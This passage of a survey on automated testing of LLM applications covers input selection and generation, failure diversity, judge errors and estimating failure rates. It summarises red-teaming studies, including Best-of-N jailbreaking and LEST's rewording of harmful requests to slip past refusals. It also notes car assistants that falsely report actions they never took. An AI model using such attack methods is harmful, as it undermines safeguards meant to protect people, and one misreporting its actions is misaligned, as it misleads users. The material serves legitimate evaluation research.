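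The failure rate on the finished benchmark also leaves out most of the tests that were run. Each final question can require 15 candidates and 45 model answers, plus the calls for writing and judging. For Llama 3.2 3B, 74 failures in 100 final questions may therefore have taken up to 4,500 answers. A selector could instead run 4,500 original questions. At Llama's original failure rate of 25.9%, even random selection would find about 1,170 failures if the pool were large enough. This comparison is unfair to ArenaBencher because many discarded candidates also caused failures, but it shows why a tester should count failures per test run rather than per test kept.

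Keeping the hardest candidates can also favour invalid ones. One rewritten problem asked for a comparison that depended on speed and distance but left out the time, which made it unsolvable. Such mistakes were uncommon. Three human experts judged 96 of 100 rewritten problems correct and 95 faithful to the original purpose. Llama's accuracy fell by nearly 48 points, so invalid questions can explain only a small part of the drop.

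### Selecting material for new questions

A pool can also consist of source material for writing inputs. Song and colleagues used 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs this way. In each round, GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions, including rewordings, for each of 40 paragraphs. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program finds other paragraphs with similar embeddings and uses some of them in the next round. It stops searching near a failing paragraph if the neighbouring paragraphs turn out to be easy.

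This method selects paragraphs close to known failures and uses a generator only to turn them into questions. As a control, Song and colleagues used the same generator on randomly drawn paragraphs, and the overall error rate barely rose over successive rounds. When they selected paragraphs by similarity, the error rate rose steeply at first and then levelled off.

Song and colleagues also compared their method with AutoBencher, which retrieves pages on a given topic and writes questions from them. Across 2,000 questions and eight models, the average error rate was 38% for their method and 30% for AutoBencher. A third system, Automated Capability Discovery, uses no source of facts outside its language model. They report finding 40.7 times as many errors as that system did, but the ratio is hard to interpret because they counted failed paragraphs for their own method and failed tasks for the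 other.

Source material makes the answers easier to check. Five students compared 1,000 of the questions with their paragraphs and found every answer present and correct. A developer could use the restaurant assistant's database as source material too. If the assistant mishandles a café with two ratings, a program could find similar records and a generator could write requests about them. The database would already contain the right answers.

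### What a pool provides

Logged requests include the half-finished and irritable messages that real users type and simulated users seldom produce, but someone has to decide how the application should have responded to each request. Benchmark questions come with answers, but the application's users didn't write the questions. To get both realistic inputs and known answers from a pool, a developer therefore has to label logged requests or find a benchmark that resembles them.

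Once every input in a pool is labeled as a pass or a failure, the total number of failures is known. Suppose 80 of 1,000 logged requests fail. A selector that finds 40 of them in 100 tests has found half, and the developer can compare that share with another selector's. If a generator finds 40 failures in 100 tests, nobody knows what share of the possible failures that is.

A fixed pool also makes it possible to estimate the overall failure rate with few tests. Huang and colleagues report that ProEval often comes within one percentage point of a model's true failure rate on a benchmark after 1 to 27 tests, because it also uses other models' results on the same questions. The failure rate among inputs from a directed generator can't be used as an estimate of the overall rate, because the generator is designed to produce inputs that fail.

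### When the pool runs out

Selection can only find failures that inputs in the pool trigger. If none of the logged requests gives a minimum rating indirectly, testing them in any order won't reveal that the assistant mishandles "nothing under four stars". Huang and colleagues give this limit as a reason for adding a generator to ProEval, which can also select from a pool. Selection also requires an existing pool, which a new application may not have.

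How soon this limit matters depends on the size of the pool, the share of it that fails and the testing budget. With 300 logged requests and a failure rate of 2%, there are six failures to find. A developer who can run 300 tests can find all six, after which only new inputs can reveal more. With 100,000 logged requests and the same failure rate, there are 2,000 failures, far more than 300 tests could find, so the better method is whichever predicts failures more accurately within the same budget.

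The case for generation is strong when the pool is small, or large but with few failures. Selection can't find more failures than the pool contains, and Lee and colleagues' results with ConvAI2 and Empathetic Dialogues show that new inputs can go well beyond what a pool contains. For pools with plenty of failures, the evidence is mixed. Editing did much better than selection on the OPT messages, only slightly better on one GPT-3.5 chatbot, and worse there once the selector had extra information. Messages written from scratch by a language model did worse than selection on both GPT-3.5 chatbots.

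These results come from older chatbots and an offensive-language classifier, so they may not carry over to an application like the restaurant assistant. A developer with a large log could find out by splitting a small budget between a selector and a generator, checking the failures by hand, and comparing how many distinct failures each found for its share of the budget. Even if the selector does better at first, it will eventually run short of failures, and the developer can then move the rest of the budget to the generator.

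## Does aiming at known failures narrow what is found?

A search that focuses on known failures may find only one kind of failure. To test this, Sorokin and colleagues added a reward for variety to STELLAR, the program that recombines the features of requests that drew poor replies. The new version, STELLAR-D, which appeared in September 2026, found 27–44% fewer failures than the original on four of the five systems they tested. When they compared equal numbers of failures from the two versions, STELLAR-D's were usually more varied.

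### What to do with a known failure

Researchers disagree about how earlier failures should affect the next test:

| Method | Known passes | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ART | moves away | moves away |
| Yoon and colleagues' selector | moves away | ignores them |
| Yoon and colleagues' proposed generator | moves away | moves toward them |
| STELLAR-D | ignores them | moves away, but favours inputs with poor replies |

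The question barely arose when ART was new. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a first version whose reference set held only inputs that had not caused a failure. If testing stops at the first failure, there are no other inputs to include. A tester of an LLM application usually continues well past the first failure and has to decide what to do with the failing inputs.

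Yoon and colleagues want similar failures because a developer can see a pattern in them. Similar failures are also useful for checking a repair. Suppose a developer adds a sentence to the restaurant assistant's prompt, and it fixes 80% of the requests that give the minimum rating indirectly. If the developer knows only two such requests, there is a 64% chance that both will pass and the problem will seem solved. With 20 independent examples, the chance that all pass is only about 1%.

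The argument for variety is that an application can have several weaknesses at once. The most common failure in BMW's car-control assistant was carrying out only part of a request. But the assistant also left lights off when the driver said to "turn" them without adding "on", asked for confirmation it didn't need, changed things nobody had mentioned, and reported changes it had not made. A developer could collect a hundred examples of half-completed requests and learn nothing about the other problems, which may need different repairs.

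### How STELLAR-D spreads its search

STELLAR-D keeps the original's features, crossover and mutation, and adds three steps:

1. The program stores failures in an archive. A new failure enters only if its embedding is more than 0.2 away from every failure already there, so near copies don't fill the archive.
2. Each test gets an extra score, the distance from its text to the nearest failure in the archive. The search prefers large distances as well as poor replies.
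3. The program replaces the lowest-ranked tests in the population, which should be ones that didn't fail, with new random combinations of features.

A second variant, STELLAR-DS, changes only the last step. For each test it replaces, it draws several random combinations and inserts the one farthest from the archive. This "greedy" step is adaptive random testing with a reference set that contains only failures.

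The extra score changes which tests survive. Suppose two requests get replies with equal content scores, but the first reply scores 0.4 for wording and the second 0.5. The original search ranks the first request higher. If the first request is 0.1 from a known failure and the second is 0.6 away, STELLAR-D ranks them equally because each is better on one measure. A request with a perfect reply can also share the top rank if it is farther from the archive than both. Some of the population may therefore be unusual requests that the assistant handles well, which helps explain why STELLAR-D finds fewer failures.

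In the earlier example, the assistant failed on "Any decent tacos round here? Nothing under four stars". The proposed generator's combined score favours a similar request for ramen, at a distance of 0.2 from that failure. STELLAR-D's distance score favours the request about breakfast for nine people and a dog, at 0.9. If the ramen request also failed, it would count as a failure but would not enter the archive, because its distance doesn't exceed 0.2.

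New inputs can move away from failures in this way and still keep what caused them, because crossover can pass on a feature such as slang to a request about something else.

### The cost in failures

Sorokin and colleagues compared the original search, the two diversified variants, random search and a method that covers combinations of four features. They tested five systems: standalone models that receive harmful requests, an open-source and a BMW navigation assistant, and an open-source and a BMW car-control assistant. Running these systems with different models gave 18 configurations. Each method had six two-hour runs on each configuration. They report more than a million tests, but their average of about 900 tests per run implies roughly 520,000.

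The table gives the average number of failures per run, taken across the models for each system:

| System | Original search | STELLAR-D | Greedy variant | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 |
| Open-source navigation | 136 | 89 | 91 | 50 |
| BMW navigation | 196 | 143 | 147 | 125 |
| Open-source car control | 90 | 56 | 50 | 25 |

With GPT-5 on the open-source navigation assistant, the original search found 209 failures, STELLAR-D 128, the greedy variant 116 and random search 56. The diversified variants found many fewer failures than the original search, but still at least twice as many as random search. On BMW's navigation assistant, their results were much closer to those of random search.

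BMW's car-control assistant was harder to search. With GPT-5, STELLAR-D found 31 failures, the greedy variant 29 and random search 32. No guided method, including the original search, did significantly better than the unguided ones in that configuration.

With GPT-4o, the original, undiversified search averaged 216 failures, and the diversified variants averaged about half as many (96 and 114), with standard deviations of 17 or less. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion, which calls the failure rates "comparable", or its discussion of harmful requests, which reports no statistically relevant difference between them.

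### Fifty failures of one type, or ten of five types

Which of two generators ranks higher can depend on whether we count failures or types of failure. Suppose the restaurant assistant has five types of failure, and generators X and Y each run the same number of tests. X finds 50 failures, all caused by indirect ratings. Y finds ten, two of each type. X is better for a developer who wants to understand and repair the problem with ratings, while Y is better for one who wants to know the different ways the assistant fails.

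Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, used two measures that separate these cases. Both start by clustering the failures that all the methods found. For k clusters:

coverage = (number of clusters in which the method has at least one failure) / k

evenness = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Here p₁ is the share of the method's failures that fall in cluster 1, and so on. Empty clusters add nothing. The paper calls evenness "normalised entropy". If the clusters match the five types, X has a coverage of 20% and an evenness of 0, while Y has a coverage of 100% and an evenness of 1.

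A method that finds more failures has more chances to reach every cluster. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guided search with a reward for variety covered up to 3.6 times as many clusters as random search (86% compared with 24%, on captions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash). But at a failure threshold close to the one used in the study, guided search produced about 32 failures per run and random search only about five, which is too few to reach many clusters however varied they are. *ProbeLLM* has the same problem. It found more clusters of failures in models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86) and took this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways, but part of that correlation could come from having more failures to cluster.

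The STELLAR-D experiments therefore used equal-sized samples. For each run, Sorokin and colleagues took the smallest number of failures that any method had found, drew that many at random from every method's failures, and measured coverage. They repeated the draw 20 times and averaged the results:

| System | Original search | STELLAR-D | Greedy variant | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 50% | 60% | 58% | **65%** |
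| Open-source navigation | 75% | 84% | **86%** | 82% |
| BMW navigation | 94% | 98% | **99%** | 94% |
| Open-source car control | 47% | 47% | 50% | **54%** |
| BMW car control | 95% | **96%** | **96%** | **96%** |
| Average | 72% | 77% | **78%** | **78%** |

For the same number of failures, then, the original search finds the least varied failures of the four methods, and rewarding variety removes most or all of the difference between it and random search. Evenness shows a similar pattern, averaging 85% for the original search, 88% for STELLAR-D and 89% for both the greedy variant and random search.

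The percentages aren't comparable across systems. On the open-source car-control assistant, random search found only about 16 failures per run with one model, so it could cover at most about 16 clusters. On the two BMW systems, almost every method covered almost every cluster, which left little room for improvement.

Tests can be narrow even when no feedback guides them. The method that covers combinations of four features uses no test results, yet its coverage on the open-source car-control assistant was only 28%. It found 57 failures there on average, about as many as STELLAR-D, but its failures were much more alike than STELLAR-D's.

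### What equal-sized samples hide

Now add generator Z, which finds 50 failures of all five types, 30 of one type and five of each of the others. The last column gives the average coverage in random samples of ten failures:

| Generator | Failures | Types found | Coverage in samples of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 1 | 20% |
| Y | 10 | 5 | 100% |
| Z | 50 | 5 | 75% |

Z found everything that Y found and 40 more failures, but its coverage is lower because a sample of ten of its failures misses each of the rarer types about 31% of the time. Coverage measures how varied such a sample is on average, so finding more failures does not in itself raise it.

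This affects the comparison between the original search and STELLAR-D. With GPT-5 on the open-source navigation assistant, the smallest average count was about 49, so each sample included fewer than a quarter of the original search's 209 failures. A type that accounted for two of the 209 would be missing from about 59% of such samples. The equal-sized samples therefore can't show whether the original search found fewer types than STELLAR-D in its two hours, as many, or more.

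On the open-source navigation assistant, the greedy variant probably found more types of failure in total than random search. It found nearly twice as many failures, and equal-sized samples of each method's failures were about equally varied.

The earlier *STELLAR* experiments compared all the failures each method had found, and the original search sometimes did better than random search. On the open-source navigation assistant with GPT-5-Chat, the original search covered 96% of clusters, compared with 87% for random search. In the later study, which used equal-sized samples and GPT-5, the original search covered 81%, compared with 88% for random search. The models, clustering method and time limits also changed between the studies, so the change in sampling may not explain the whole reversal.

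With harmful requests, though, the earlier experiments give the clearest evidence that aiming at failures narrows what a search finds. The original search covered 79% of clusters on DeepSeek-V3 and 82% on Mistral 7B, while random search covered 89% and 92%. The original search covered fewer clusters even though it found more failures on both models and so had more chances to reach each cluster. It covered less than random search for four of the six models, the same for one, and slightly more for GPT-5-Chat.

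A more direct measure would count the types of failure that each method finds for the same budget. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by trial and error, sets out to count distinct failure behaviours with an equal number of simulator runs for each method.

### Different inputs, same failure

Clusters also don't match types of failure exactly. STELLAR-D rewards distance between the embeddings of requests, and the researchers clustered failures by embeddings of the request and reply together. Ten requests about ten kinds of venue could therefore fall into several clusters even if the assistant dropped the minimum rating from the search every time. Some of the improvement in coverage may reflect a wider range of subjects rather than more types of failure.

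Biagiola and Tonella measured the variety of inputs and of behaviour separately, and found that the two can differ widely. They searched for tracks on which an agent driving a simulated car leaves the road. A genetic search, which combines tests by crossover as STELLAR does, started from known failures and found 42 failing tracks. The tracks were very varied, with an evenness of 98%, but the car's paths on them had an evenness of 13%. A simpler search that changed one track at a time found only 11 failures, but the car's paths had an evenness of 87%.

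Biagiola and Tonella's results also count against the idea that starting from known failures must narrow a search. They compared searches started from random settings with searches started from failures recorded while the agent was learning. Across three tasks, four versions of the search and five measures, known failures were the better starting point in 21 of 60 comparisons, and random settings were never significantly better. Thirteen of those 21 comparisons were on measures of variety. Biagiola and Tonella explain that the recorded failures were already varied because they came from many successive versions of the agent. A developer whose known failures all involve one topic, such as tacos, can't expect the same benefit.

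Counting clusters of similar text can rank methods differently from counting known problems. In the car-manual contest, each failure was the omission of a specific safety warning, so the organisers could count types of failure directly. On average across the results that Sorokin and colleagues report, random generation covered 85% of the clusters of failing questions, and ATLAS, the tool that favoured unexplored warnings, covered 83%. But ATLAS exposed omissions of 54% of the warnings, compared with 41% for random generation.

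Expert judgement is also uncertain. Two of the six car-control types are unrequested changes and false confirmations, and their examples begin with the same request and end with the same reply. In the longer example, the driver complains about the open windows and the headlights. The shorter one leaves out that complaint, so the assistant's actions count as unrequested. The expert's types are still more useful to a developer than raw clusters, but Sorokin and colleagues don't report how many of the six types each search method found.

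### When to aim and when to spread

Sorokin and colleagues recommend the original search when the number of failures matters most, and a diversified variant, preferably the greedy one, when variety matters too. The choice also depends on how many failures a person has time to read. If a developer will read only 20, the variety of those 20 matters far more than the difference between 196 and 125 failures, so coverage in equal-sized samples is close to the measure the developer needs.

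Instead of reading a random 20, the developer could cluster the failures and read a few from each cluster. This would recover all five of generator Z's failure types if the clusters roughly matched the types. It wouldn't help with generator X, which never produced failures of the other four types. Variety during the search is therefore most valuable for a new application, when nobody knows what types of failure exist.

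Aiming at known failures makes more sense once the developer has found a type of failure worth repairing. Generating inputs close to those failures can show which wordings trigger the problem, and then supply enough new examples to check the repair. If the type is dangerous, such as an assistant saying the headlights are on when they are off, 50 examples of it may be more useful than ten harmless failures of five types.

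For deciding when to stop exploring, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest can estimate how many species are still missing from the sample, largely from how many have turned up only once or twice. Böhme treats test inputs as the insects and program behaviours as the species. A standard estimate of the chance that the next find is new is:

chance of a new type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of failures found)

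If 40 failures include six types that have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 15%, and more exploration is likely to be worthwhile. With only one such type, the chance is 2.5%, and the developer could reasonably switch to repairing the failures already found.

The formula assumes that every failure comes from the same random process, but a directed generator changes how it chooses inputs based on earlier results. Böhme found that such estimates still worked reasonably well for a program that adapts its inputs in this way, and that they improved as the number of tests grew. Those trials ran for months in total on conventional software, so an estimate from 40 failures is much rougher. The estimate also covers only the failure types that the generator can reach.

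## How many of the failures are real, and what do they say about ordinary use?

A test can fail even when the application has done nothing wrong. In October 2026, researchers had people check 312 failures that judge models had flagged in two commercial models, and the reviewers confirmed only 19. Even when the failures are real, the share of tests that fail is a poor guide to how often a driver will get a bad answer, because a directed generator searches for inputs that are likely to fail.

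### How a failure can be false

Some requests are impossible to satisfy. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and there is none nearby. If the assistant says so and suggests a Greek one, the reply is helpful, but a program that compares the restaurant's record with the request will find an unmet condition. Sorokin and colleagues therefore don't count a failed navigation test when no matching place exists. This rule probably also discards some real failures, such as an assistant inventing an Italian restaurant because it couldn't find one.

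The expected answer can also be wrong. In the car-control tests, a program picks a target state for the car and the generator puts it into words. The program's list of features allows temperatures from 16 to 26 degrees, yet one of the failing requests that Sorokin and colleagues quote asks for 28. If the target was 26, an assistant that did as the driver asked would lose points for it. (That test exposed a real failure anyway, because the assistant said it had turned off headlights that were still on.)

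Sometimes there is no clear right answer. One request ended "drop the temperature 25 degrees, will you?", and the assistant asked whether to set the cabin to 25°C. BMW's expert classed this as an unnecessary question, but checking seems reasonable, because the driver had literally asked for the car to be 25 degrees colder. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes such legitimate disagreements from careless labels and from examples with no settled answer because the instructions are vague.

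Finally, the judge can misread a good reply. Two numbers describe how well a judge detects failures. Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad replies that the judge flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sorokin and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with human ones:

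| Application | F1 score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.79 | 1,000 labelled question–answer pairs from a public collection |
| Navigation | 0.71 | 30 pairs, rated by ten people at BMW |
| Car control | 0.96 | 50 pairs, labelled by eight people |

For navigation and car control, the judge grades only the wording of a reply, while a program checks the content. Even so, a score of 0.71 leaves a lot of room for error. If the score refers to detecting bad replies, precision could be as low as 55%. Precision would be lower still in an application that seldom fails, because the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the 30 replies. The human raters also disagreed about how direct a reply was, with a kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

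The generators did better than the judges. In samples of generated requests, experts found 93.5% valid for navigation and 96% for car control. But a developer reads the requests that fail, and invalid requests can be much more common among those than among all generated requests.

### What a search rewards

Suppose the restaurant assistant replies badly to 1% of ordinary requests, and the judge catches 90% of bad replies but wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. In 1,000 tests, the judge catches 9 of the 10 bad replies and rejects about 50 of the 990 good ones. The developer receives about 59 reported failures, and only 15% of them are real.

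A directed generator then starts to favour one kind of request or another. The second row below is what the tester hopes for, requests that the assistant handles badly. The third row is a kind of request that leads to replies the judge often misreads, perhaps because they contain slang:

| Kind of request | Bad replies per 1,000 | Good replies wrongly rejected | Reported failures | Share that are real |
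|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5% | 59 | 15% |
| Hard for the assistant | 100 | 5% | 135 | 67% |
| Confusing for the judge | 10 | 30% | 306 | 3% |

Directing tests toward real failures raises the share of reported failures that are real. But the search can use only the fourth column, where the confusing requests score more than twice as well as the hard ones, so it will generate more confusing requests.

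*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label over 6,000 replies that a judge had marked as harmful, from several methods of attacking models. Many attacks looked more successful than they were because of the judges' mistakes. Best-of-N was among the worst affected. It tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, then 1,000 tries will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, and 10,000 tries almost always will.

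Answer keys contain mistakes too, so using one in place of a judge doesn't solve the problem. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) looked at sentences from film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. Of the 45 labels that were least plausible according to Llama 2 70B, 75% were wrong, as were 67% of the 136 least plausible. When a good model strongly disagrees with an answer key, the key is often wrong, so a search for the model's worst failures collects errors in the key.

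### 312 reported failures and 19 real ones

The October study, *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026), presents LEST, a tool that tests developers' claims about their own models. The researchers found 56 safety claims in the system cards (published safety reports) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 29 of which a tester could check by sending prompts.

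They then chose 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, all of which the models ought to refuse. LEST altered these with seven operations, such as swapping a word for a synonym, paraphrasing, or replacing one ethnic or religious group with another. For example, a request for ways to filter out job applicants by gender became a request for ways to do it "quietly". Automatic checks removed altered prompts that were ungrammatical or too different in meaning from the original, which left 1,836.

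Both models received every request. Three judge models classified each response as a refusal or as compliance by majority vote. A response counted as a candidate failure if the model refused the original request but complied with the altered one. There were 312 candidate failures among about 3,400 eligible responses, an apparent failure rate of 9%.

Three researchers then judged whether each candidate's altered prompt was still harmful in the same way. It was for 88 candidates and wasn't for 159, while the other 65 were unclear or left the researchers divided. For the 135 prompts that were still harmful or unclear, the researchers also judged whether the model had really complied, and in 94 cases it hadn't. Only 19 candidates passed both checks, so the confirmed failure rate was about 0.6%. Even so, those 19 contradicted six of the nine claims that could be tested with these prompts by looking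 for refusals.

LEST's generator picked prompts and operations at random and never used the models' responses to decide what to write next, so the false failures came from sorting the results afterwards. In a general sample of 150 altered prompts, 89% kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the 312 candidates. When an alteration accidentally makes a request harmless, the model is likely to answer it, and the answer then looks like a failure.

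A directed generator would sort its results in this way after every round and write the next inputs from whatever was left. False failures could then multiply, as in the third row of the table above. Moshood and colleagues didn't test this, so their 6% doesn't estimate the rate for directed tests. Their result does show that a validity rate of 93.5% or 96% among all inputs doesn't guarantee the same rate among those that fail.

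### Which checks help

Repeating a test is the easiest check, but it removes only failures that happen by chance. Moshood and colleagues ran each of the 312 candidate prompts four more times, and the judges labelled about 80% of the new responses as compliance. Most of the candidates were still false positives, because a model will keep answering a harmless question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies before counting a behaviour as harmful, which should help when a judge's errors vary from one reply to the next.

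Adding judges has a similar weakness. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used a panel of three judges to confirm failures. Any two of them agreed on 80–87% of verdicts, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly below zero, so they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Raw agreement was high because 90–97% of all verdicts were "failure". Two judges who each said "failure" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of cases.

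No judge is needed when a program can check the answer. In the car-control tests, a program compares the car's final state with the target and confirms that nothing else has changed. It can't misread a reply, but it will still apply a wrong target, such as 26 degrees. This is why the people who audited *ProbeLLM* examined its expected answers as well as its verdicts.

Taking the expected behaviour from a specification deals with that problem. If the developer has written that the assistant should tell the user when no place fits, the impossible request has a right answer. AdaT², which takes the expected behaviour from an agent's statements about its own rules, produced a higher proportion of valid tests than its predecessor. But a specification covers only what somebody wrote down. In the LEST study, complying with a harmful request would contradict only 11 of the 56 safety claims. Someone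 also still has to decide whether a given reply follows the rule.

Human review can catch every kind of error described here, and checking the reported failures in the worked example means reading only 59 of the 1,000 replies. But reviewers also disagree with each other. The three LEST researchers had a kappa of 0.56, and they remained split on whether 18 of the prompts had kept their intent. Reading only the failures also misses bad replies that the judge passed, so the developer should read a random sample of the passes as well.

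The best time to review a failure is before it goes back to the generator. AdaTest does this by having a person remove invalid tests in each round. Even a quick look at a few failures per round could keep the search from concentrating on requests that the judge grades incorrectly.

If the developer only wants a total, a sample of human verdicts can correct the judge's count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978, which for failures becomes:

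true failure rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the ordinary requests above, the reported rate is 5.85% before rounding, and (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) recovers the true 1%. The correction still works when bad replies become more or less common, as long as the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, but a directed search can change both. If a developer measured the 5% false-alarm rate on ordinary requests and applied it to the confusing ones, the formula would put the failure rate at 30%, when it is really 1%. The human verdicts therefore have to come from the generator's own tests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator is close to zero.

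### From directed tests to a rate in use

Suppose every reported failure is real, and that 90% of drivers' requests state the minimum rating plainly while 10% only hint at it. The assistant fails on 5% of the plain requests and 30% of the indirect ones, so it fails on 7.5% of drivers' requests overall. A tester looking for failures runs 20 plain requests and 80 indirect ones, and finds 1 failure in the first group and 24 in the second. The failure rate in the tests is 25%, more than three times the rate in use.

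Importance weighting corrects for this. It counts each result more heavily if the tester chose that kind of input less often than users do:

estimated failure rate = (1/M) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

Here M is the number of tests, p(x) is the chance that a user sends input x, q(x) is the chance that the tester chooses it, and fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Plain requests have a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and indirect ones a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The estimate is (1 × 4.5 + 24 × 0.125) / 100 = 7.5%, which is the true rate.

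The large weight on the 20 plain requests makes the estimate sensitive to chance. With no failures among them, the estimate would have been 3%, and with two it would have been 12%. The tester used most of the test runs on other requests, which hardly affect the estimate.

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the idea to a pool of N inputs from which a program draws M, one at a time and without repeats. The result of the m-th test gets the weight:

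v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

Here q is the chance that the program would pick this input from those still in the pool. For the first of 100 tests from a pool of 1,000, an even draw gives every input a 0.001 chance of being picked and a weight of 1. An input four times as likely to be picked gets a weight of 0.32, and an input half as likely gets 1.90.

The program learns to predict which inputs the model will get wrong and gives those a higher chance of being tested. Kossen and colleagues explain that inputs should ideally be chosen with probability proportional to their expected error. Looking for failures can therefore give a better estimate of the overall failure rate than random testing, as long as the program still selects inputs by chance and records each one's probability of selection. Berrada and colleagues found that the method typically reduced the estimation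 error for language models by 25–50%, using a small model that needs little compute to make the predictions. Newer versions, such as *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), still draw from a fixed pool of inputs.

### When a language model writes the inputs

Nobody knows p, the chance that a driver will say exactly "Any decent tacos round here? Nothing under four stars." The chance that the generator writes that sentence, q, is also hard to find. With an open-weight model, you can compute how probable a sentence was given its prompt, but the prompt changes as results come in, and a filter then discards most of the candidates.

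Always running the highest-scoring candidate makes the problem worse, because the others have no chance of being chosen. Weighting the results can't correct for inputs that the tester would never choose. For example, if the generator writes only indirect requests, no weighting of their results will show how often plain requests fail.

Rare failures are easier to estimate on one fixed prompt, because the model itself supplies the probability of each possible reply, whereas no model supplies the probability of what drivers will say. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that even on a fixed prompt, the weights that correct for sampling from an altered model can become extremely large when that model seldom produces some of the original's failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only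 from the original model and gives more of the budget to half-written replies that seem to be heading for a failure.

A developer could weight by kind of request instead of by sentence, as in the example above, and use logs to find how common each kind is. That is accurate only if the generator's indirect requests fail about as often as drivers' indirect requests do, and a generator built to find failures will tend to write harder ones. Asking for realistic requests may narrow the gap, though a realistic request can still be rare. *PQR* (2026), a directed generator for question-answering agents, has three models rate how human each query sounds, and their ratings correlate fairly well with people's (0.73). Of the methods compared, it found the most realistic unsafe cases, though it didn't have the highest failure rate.

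It is simpler to measure the failure rate separately, on a random sample of logged requests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if the true rate were 1%, 299 random tests would all pass less than 5% of the time. If all 299 pass, that is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. The same standard of evidence for a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests.

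*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a way to extrapolate to rare failures. The researchers estimate each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size. They used this pattern to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

### Comparing versions on known failures

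Developers also keep old failures as a test set for the next version, and an earlier debate about benchmarks applies to this practice. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) asked people to write examples that a language model would get wrong and another person would get right. Dynabench collects examples in the same way. Its supporters argued that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy.

Bowman and Dahl objected that a model can do well on such a test set by making different errors instead of fewer. Suppose versions A and B of the restaurant assistant each fail on 5% of drivers' requests, but never on the same ones. On a test set made of A's failures, A scores 0% and B scores 100%. The set also leaves out the requests A handles well, so it doesn't measure whether B does worse on them.

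Later work supports part of this objection. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs that adversarial test sets are especially hard for the model they were built to fool, and advises against using that model to measure their difficulty. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial sets may give rare events too much weight.

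*Dynabench* (2021) acknowledges that collecting only adversarial examples raises the risk of unnatural data, but reports that models trained on both adversarial and original kinds of data did as well as before, or slightly better, on the original kind. That is a good reason to train on adversarial examples, but the failure rate on them still doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

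Bowman and Dahl do see a place for adversarial competitions alongside a conventional benchmark. These competitions compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. A developer could compare two versions of an application in the same way, by running the generator afresh on both with equal budgets and counting the failures that a person confirms. This only works if the generator's success rate differs between good and bad versions. Kaur points out that a method which succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind it tested.
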